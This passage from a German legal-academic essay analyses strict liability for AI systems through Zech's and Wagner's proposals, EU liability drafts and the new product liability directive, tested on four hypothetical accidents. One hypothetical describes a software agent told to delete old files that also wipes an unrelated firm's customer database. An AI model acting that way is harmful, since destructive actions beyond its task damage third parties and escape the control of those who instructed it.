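The 20-year period is harder to apply. Most neural networks, the learning systems behind current AI, learn by a method called backpropagation. It has been widely known since 1986 but became useful on a large scale only around 2010, when enough data and computing power were available. If backpropagation is the technology, liability ended in 2006, before most of the products existed. If each newly trained version counts as a technology, every update starts another 20 years, and the period may never start for a company that keeps its version secret. Zech chose patent concepts to make liability predictable, but they leave it unclear when the period starts for learning systems.

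### Producers and professional operators

In his 2020 paper on AI, Zech attributes the new risks to three developments:

- **Learning ability** can lead to behaviour that no programmer planned, and it gives some of the control to whoever trains the system.
- **Robotics** connects software to sensors and moving parts, so that it can injure people directly. A conventional program usually causes physical harm only if a person acts on the information it provides.
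- **Connectivity** means that false data from one system can cause an accident involving another, which makes the cause harder to prove.

Automation also changes who can prevent accidents. In a self-driving car, the driver becomes a passenger and the programmers largely determine how the car moves. Zech (2021) concludes in *Liability for AI* that strict liability for high-risk systems should fall mainly on producers. He would extend it only to operators with special expertise whose main business is running digital systems, such as a company with a fleet of automated cars, but not to a family with a household robot.

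This reverses his 2016 preference. He now argues that the strict liability of car owners mainly spreads the cost of accidents and does little to prevent them. He also expects compulsory insurance for every owner to be difficult to organise because there will be so many digital systems. He criticises the European Parliament's 2020 draft because it placed strict liability on operators and might have left out producers.

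Zech wants this liability to apply only to clearly defined systems, with clear conditions and maximum amounts, so that companies can calculate what they may have to pay. He judges a system's risk by both its technology and the sector that uses it. Neither paper proposes a general clause or revives the novelty clause of 2013, although the 2021 paper keeps the idea that liability should run parallel to patents. Companies could predict their liability more easily under Zech's rule than under either clause. But the legislature would again have to define the dangerous systems first, so the delay that Kötz and Zech had both criticised could return.

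### Accident insurance where nobody can trace the cause

Strict liability still requires proof of who caused the harm. For example, an automated van might hit a cyclist because it received false data about the road from one of forty nearby vehicles or from a traffic platform. The cyclist can identify the van, so its producer would have to pay. But nobody can trace the supplier of the false data, who therefore has no reason to be more careful. In other cases it may be impossible to identify any responsible system, and the victim would receive nothing.

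As a long-term solution, Zech suggests discussing public accident insurance for AI, modelled on German workplace accident insurance. The cyclist would only have to prove that a system of a kind covered by the insurance was an essential cause of the injury. Producers and professional operators would pay contributions according to the risk of their systems, with surcharges for misconduct, and the insurance would replace their liability. A public body would run the scheme and collect information about accidents. It could also reclaim what it paid out from anyone who had caused an accident through a breach of duty.

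In 2016 Zech had considered accident insurance inferior to liability because it gives neither manufacturers nor users a reason to reduce risk. Graded contributions and claims for repayment partly solve this problem. However, grading contributions accurately requires accident statistics, which do not exist for a new technology. An experienced insurer can investigate the accident better than an injured cyclist, but without records it cannot identify the source of the false data either. The scheme therefore compensates victims better than it prevents accidents.

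### The debate at the Jurists' Forum

The German Jurists' Forum (Deutscher Juristentag) is an association of lawyers that debates legal reforms and votes on recommendations. At its 73rd meeting, it considered whether decisions by autonomous digital systems require new rules on responsibility and liability. Zech's 112-page report on this question appeared in 2020 in the volume by Zech, Steinmeyer and colleagues. Zech cites the report in his 2021 paper for his views on producers, expert operators and accident insurance.

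The 73rd Deutscher Juristentag met in Bonn in September 2022, with about 1,500 participants. According to Betriebs-Berater's *Beschlüsse des 73. Deutschen Juristentags* (2022), its private law section recommended that courts make producers' liability under § 823 BGB stricter. Gerhard Wagner, who chaired the section, called its resolutions surprisingly progressive by the Juristentag's standards. The recommendation resembles the short-term step Zech suggests in his 2020 paper, that courts adapt duties of care and the burden of proof until the legislature acts. The recommendation would help victims who cannot see inside a manufacturer's business, but § 823 would still require a breach of duty.

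The Arbeitsgruppe „Digitaler Neustart“, a working group of the German states' justice ministers, examined the European Commission's liability proposals of September 2022 in *Haftungsfragen der Künstlichen Intelligenz*. It concluded that Germany did not need new strict liabilities for manufacturers and operators of AI systems, with or without the European proposals.

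## How a general clause would treat harm by AI systems

The working group's view that Germany needs no new strict liabilities for AI is easiest to test on particular accidents. In each of the following four, everybody involved took due care. The delivery robot in the shopping arcade breaks a pedestrian's wrist. A driverless car hits a cyclist. A hospital uses diagnostic software that errs less often than doctors do, but it overlooks a patient's tumour. A company instructs a software agent, a program that carries out tasks on computers by itself, to delete old files, and the agent also wipes the customer database of an unrelated firm.

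The general clause is also assumed to follow the common pattern of the German proposals. Under it, the operator of a source of special danger must pay compensation if that danger kills or injures a person or damages property, and the existing statutes take priority over the clause.

### Autonomy as a danger

Wagner (2021), in *Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, does not accept the usual argument that autonomy is a special danger because nobody can fully predict what a learning system will do. In his view, only the probability and severity of harm count, so an autonomous system that causes less harm than the human it replaces is not especially dangerous. The legislature reasoned similarly when it exempted slow vehicles from § 7 StVG.

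If a court ignores this comparison, the hospital could have a financial reason to keep the more harmful method. Suppose that in 1,000 scans showing a tumour, doctors miss 30 tumours, six of them through carelessness, while the software misses 20. Each miss causes €200,000 of harm. If the doctors read the scans, patients suffer €6 million of harm, but the hospital pays only €1.2 million because it is liable only for the careless errors. If the software reads them, patients suffer €4 million of harm, and under the general clause the hospital pays all of it. The hospital would therefore pay €2.8 million less in damages if it kept using doctors.

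One difficulty with Wagner's answer is that some of the 20 patients the software fails have tumours that a doctor would have found. It is little comfort to them that patients as a group are better off. This is a reason to compensate them, but it does not show that the software is especially dangerous.

The more serious difficulty is that the probability and severity of harm are sometimes unknown, as they were for genetic engineering in 1990. Wagner (2026), in *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, an expert opinion for the Bundestag on the bill of that name, acknowledges that the law on genetic engineering is stricter because its harms are especially hard to predict. He sees no reason to extend this strictness to other fields.

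That is convincing for diagnostic software that hospitals have tested on thousands of scans. It is less convincing for the software agent if nobody has reliable figures on how often such agents damage other people's systems and the next version may behave differently. An operator who does not know the error rate cannot show that it is lower than a human's. A general clause can therefore take autonomy into account as a source of uncertainty, but should give it less weight as experience accumulates.

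### The robot and the car

The delivery robot easily meets most conditions of the clause. It is a physical thing, so it would satisfy even the restriction to embodied dangers that Kötz proposed in 1970. The company is its operator, a broken wrist is a bodily injury, and witnesses can confirm that the robot hit the pedestrian. If the pedestrian had tripped over a parked robot, however, the company could reply that a box left on the floor would have caused the same fall.

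A parcel robot moving at walking pace is much harder to call a special danger. Most injuries will be minor, and after a few years the company may be able to show that injuries are rare. The pedestrian's best argument is a comparison with e-scooters, which had also fallen outside § 7 StVG because they are slow. Hausding's *Regelung für Schadensersatzansprüche bei Unfällen mit E-Rollern* (2026) reports that the government wanted to make keepers liable so that victims could claim damages more easily. The Bundesrat's *Gesetz zur Haftung bei Unfällen mit Elektrokleinstfahrzeugen im Straßenverkehr* (2026) records that the Bundestag passed the bill unchanged on 9 July 2026.

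Under a general clause, a court could treat the robot as a comparable risk. Without one, the new act does not help the pedestrian, because it deals with small electric vehicles in road traffic. The act is also a recent example of the delay that Kötz criticised. Germany had allowed e-scooters on its roads since 2019, so the legislature took seven years to deal with a simple and very visible machine.

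The clause would not change the result for the cyclist. Under § 7 StVG the keeper of a car is liable whether or not a person is driving. Without a driver, the victim loses the additional claim under § 18 StVG, which presumes the driver's fault. But the legislature has doubled the maximum liability for automated driving, to €10 million per accident for death and injury and €2 million for property damage. The keeper's compulsory insurer pays, and can try to recover the money from the producer if the car was defective.

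### The tumour and the database

The diagnostic software runs on a computer and produces a result that a doctor reads, so it cannot physically hit anyone. Kötz's restriction of 1970 would exclude it, while Will's "source of heightened danger" could include it.

Even under Will's wording, the patient would have to explain what danger the software created. The tumour was already there and the software failed to find it, whereas strict liability normally concerns things that cause harm themselves. The clause would fit better if the software had reported a tumour that did not exist and a surgeon had then removed healthy tissue.

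The patient must also prove causation by showing that earlier treatment would have led to a better outcome, which is often uncertain with cancer. In ordinary medical liability, § 630h BGB presumes causation after a gross error in treatment. A clause that does not depend on error offers no obvious equivalent, so a patient who proves that the software is a special danger could still lose because causation remains unproven.

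The software agent raises the most questions. It caused harm through conduct alone, the situation Zech had in mind when he criticised the restriction to embodied dangers. The loss may also fall outside the clause. Deleting data can count as damage to the disk that holds them, but a firm that rents cloud storage does not own the disk. If the agent had only overloaded the firm's website for a day, a clause limited to injury and property damage would not cover the lost sales, because they are a purely financial loss.

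The firm must also trace the deletion to the agent. The firm's records may show only that somebody used a valid password. The company that instructed the agent, or the provider whose computers ran it, probably holds the records that identify it. It is debatable which of them is the operator, because the company chose the task, but the provider can restrict what the agent does and can switch it off.

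### Producer or operator

Wagner would concentrate liability on the producer, because the producer determines how an autonomous system behaves. Zech turned to producers for the same reason in 2020. A producer can also learn from accidents across a whole series and correct every machine in it with one update.

The European Parliament took the opposite view in its resolution of 20 October 2020 on civil liability for AI. It argued that the operator controls a risk, as a car owner does, and will often be the first person the victim can identify. The pedestrian in the arcade can read the delivery company's name on the robot but may not know who wrote its software.

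The economic argument about activity levels also supports a larger role for operators than Wagner's reasoning suggests. Suppose a producer sells the same robot at the same price to two companies. One runs it for two hours a day in a quiet arcade, and the other runs it for fourteen hours a day in a crowded one. If only the producer is liable, both companies pay the same share of the expected damages through the price, and the second company has no financial reason to avoid the crowds. This problem largely disappears if the producer charges by the hour and according to the place of use, which is easier if it rents out robots than if it sells them.

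Sometimes no producer is liable. Wagner notes in his 2026 opinion that the new product liability rules exempt open-source software if its authors develop or supply it outside a business. A company that builds its agent on such software may then be the only realistic defendant.

European law also leaves the German legislature freer to impose liability on operators than on producers. The Court of Justice of the European Union treats the rules on producers' liability for defective products as exhaustive within their scope. According to Wagner, the court rejected a French provision that had extended them to property used for work. National law can still impose liability on grounds other than a defect, so a German clause covering producers of dangerous but non-defective AI might survive a challenge, while a clause covering operators would be unlikely to face one.

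### The Parliament's empty list

The Parliament's resolution contained a complete draft regulation, which did not use a general clause. It would have made operators of "high-risk" AI systems strictly liable, but only if an annex listed the type of system. For all other AI systems, the draft presumed the operator's fault and let the operator disprove it. That presumption would have helped the pedestrian, who otherwise has to identify the precaution the company neglected, but not if the company had taken due care.

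The Parliament adopted the draft with the annex empty. The European Commission was to fill and update the annex through delegated acts, which are faster to adopt than a new regulation. The draft tried to keep the certainty of the enumeration principle while reducing the delay it causes. Until the Commission acted, no operator would have been strictly liable under the annex, and nobody could have known whether parcel robots or diagnostic software would ever appear in it.

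The Parliament evidently saw this gap. It wanted strict liability to apply, as an exception, to an unlisted system that had repeatedly caused serious harm, with any later listing taking effect from the first such incident. This would have helped early victims, but operators would have learned only after the harm that they were strictly liable, which is also the main objection to a general clause.

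The draft defined high risk partly by the system's degree of autonomy, contrary to Wagner's view that only the probability and severity of harm count. It capped compensation at €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for property damage and certain economic losses. The cyclist would have been worse off under these caps than under German traffic law. The Parliament could not enact the draft alone, and in 2022 the Commission proposed two directives, neither of which included strict liability for operators.

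### Product liability from 9 December 2026

One of the two proposals became Directive (EU) 2024/2853 on liability for defective products, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026. In Germany it replaces the rules of the Product Liability Act of 1989. The government's bill for the new act is in the Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (Hausding, 2026) gives 8 October as the date of the vote, and the coalition's press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026) confirms that the Bundestag passed the act that week. The law firm CMS notes that products on the market before 9 December remain under the old rules, so courts will apply both acts for years.

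The 1989 act covers movable things and electricity, and lawyers disagreed about whether it also covers software that a customer downloads. The new rules end that dispute. *Reform des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), a presentation by the German medical technology association BVMed, lists operating systems, applications and AI systems among the products covered. *Product liability extended*, by the chambers of commerce association DIHK, notes that the new law does not cap liability, whereas the old act caps compensation for injuries from the same defect at €85 million.

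A victim need not prove that the producer was careless, but must prove that the product was defective. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people may expect or that the law requires. The court must consider, among other things, how the product is affected by any ability to keep learning after its sale. A producer therefore cannot escape liability just because its delivery robot learned dangerous behaviour after it was sold.

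This is still narrower than strict liability for a special danger. A robot can meet every reasonable expectation and still occasionally knock somebody over. The hospital's software is not defective merely because a rival program is better. If people are entitled to expect only that the software performs as well as a careful doctor, the 20 patients with overlooked tumours will struggle to prove a defect.

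The new law makes the proof easier in other respects. Courts can order the producer to disclose evidence. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the court must presume the defect or the causal link once the victim has shown that it is likely. But Wagner notes that the right to evidence does not extend to third parties. If the pedestrian sues the robot's producer, he or she cannot use this right to obtain records held only by the delivery company.

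The directive excludes information as such. Under the old directive, the Court of Justice refused to treat a newspaper's harmful health advice as a defective product. Wagner concludes that a chatbot's grossly wrong medical advice will not lead to product liability either, even if somebody falls ill. The hospital's software also supplies information, so its producer might rely on the same exclusion. A court should probably reject this argument, because the hospital bought a tool to analyse scans, and a wrong analysis means the tool failed at that task. It will still be hard to distinguish such a tool from a chatbot that comments on an uploaded scan.

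The other limit excludes property that the victim uses only for work. Wagner calls it absurd that, after the same accident, the owner of a private car can rely on the act but the owner of a delivery van cannot. The new law protects data for the first time, and Nicolas (2026) reports in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* that consumers will be able to claim for lost data. But the directive leaves out data used for professional purposes, so a family whose photographs the agent deletes may have a claim against the producer, while the firm with the customer database has none.

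### Unknown defects and the debate of 2026

The directive lets producers avoid liability if they prove that the defect was a development risk, which nobody could have discovered at the time. The government's bill kept this defence, with the existing exception for genetically modified products. Wagner supports keeping it and knows of no case in 40 years in which a producer used it successfully. The Bundesgerichtshof does not allow the defence for manufacturing defects, and producers do not need it when an older product lacks safety technology that did not yet exist, because that does not make the product defective.

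The defence may have little effect on AI because everyone in the industry knows that learning systems can behave unexpectedly. A producer will therefore struggle to argue that the danger was undiscoverable. The producer could argue that nobody could have foreseen the particular failure, and the courts would then have to decide how precisely the risk must have been known. For most victims, the requirement of a defect will be the greater obstacle.

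Wagner also opposes removing the defence for selected kinds of product. He argues that if the legislature removes the defence, it should do so for every producer and product, which the directive forbids. This resembles the complaint about unequal treatment that Kötz and others made about the list of strict liabilities. Wagner uses the argument to defend the existing rule, and it would count equally against a special rule for AI.

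Business groups thought that the reform already went too far. In its statement for the Bundestag hearing of April 2026, the DIHK warned that new duties to disclose evidence could expose trade secrets and that collective lawsuits would make Germany less attractive to companies. Wagner replied that such criticism came too late because Germany has to implement the directive, but he agreed that court proceedings should keep trade secrets confidential. The dispute was about how to apply a European law that bases liability on defects, and it added little to what Zech and Mayrhofer had said about the case for a general clause.

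### The abandoned AI Liability Directive

The Commission's other 2022 proposal was the AI Liability Directive (Europäische Kommission, *Richtlinie über KI-Haftung*, 2022). It would have kept fault liability but made claims easier to prove, through access to evidence and a presumption that the defendant's fault caused the AI system's harmful output. The Commission argued that complex and opaque systems can make it excessively difficult, or even impossible, for victims to prove their case.

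In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement. Wagner thinks the withdrawal was right. The directive would have helped few of the four victims, and none of them if everybody had taken due care. The think tank cep also pointed out that the proposal did not apply where an AI system only provided information for a decision, so it would not have covered the patient whose doctor made the final diagnosis.

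### Who remains without compensation

The results for products sold from 9 December 2026, if nobody was careless, are as follows.

| Victim | Product not defective | Product defective |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | No compensation | Robot's producer pays |
| Cyclist | Car's keeper pays, up to the cap | Keeper and producer are both liable |
| Patient | No compensation | Software's producer probably pays, if the patient proves causation |
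| Firm with the database | No compensation | No compensation |

The general clause would give the pedestrian a realistic claim if the court accepted the comparison with e-scooters. The patient would probably still lose, because the software is safer than a doctor and did not cause the tumour. The firm is in the worst position under existing law, and a clause restricted to embodied dangers would not help it. A wider clause could help only if the court treated uncertainty as a danger and deleted data as damaged property.
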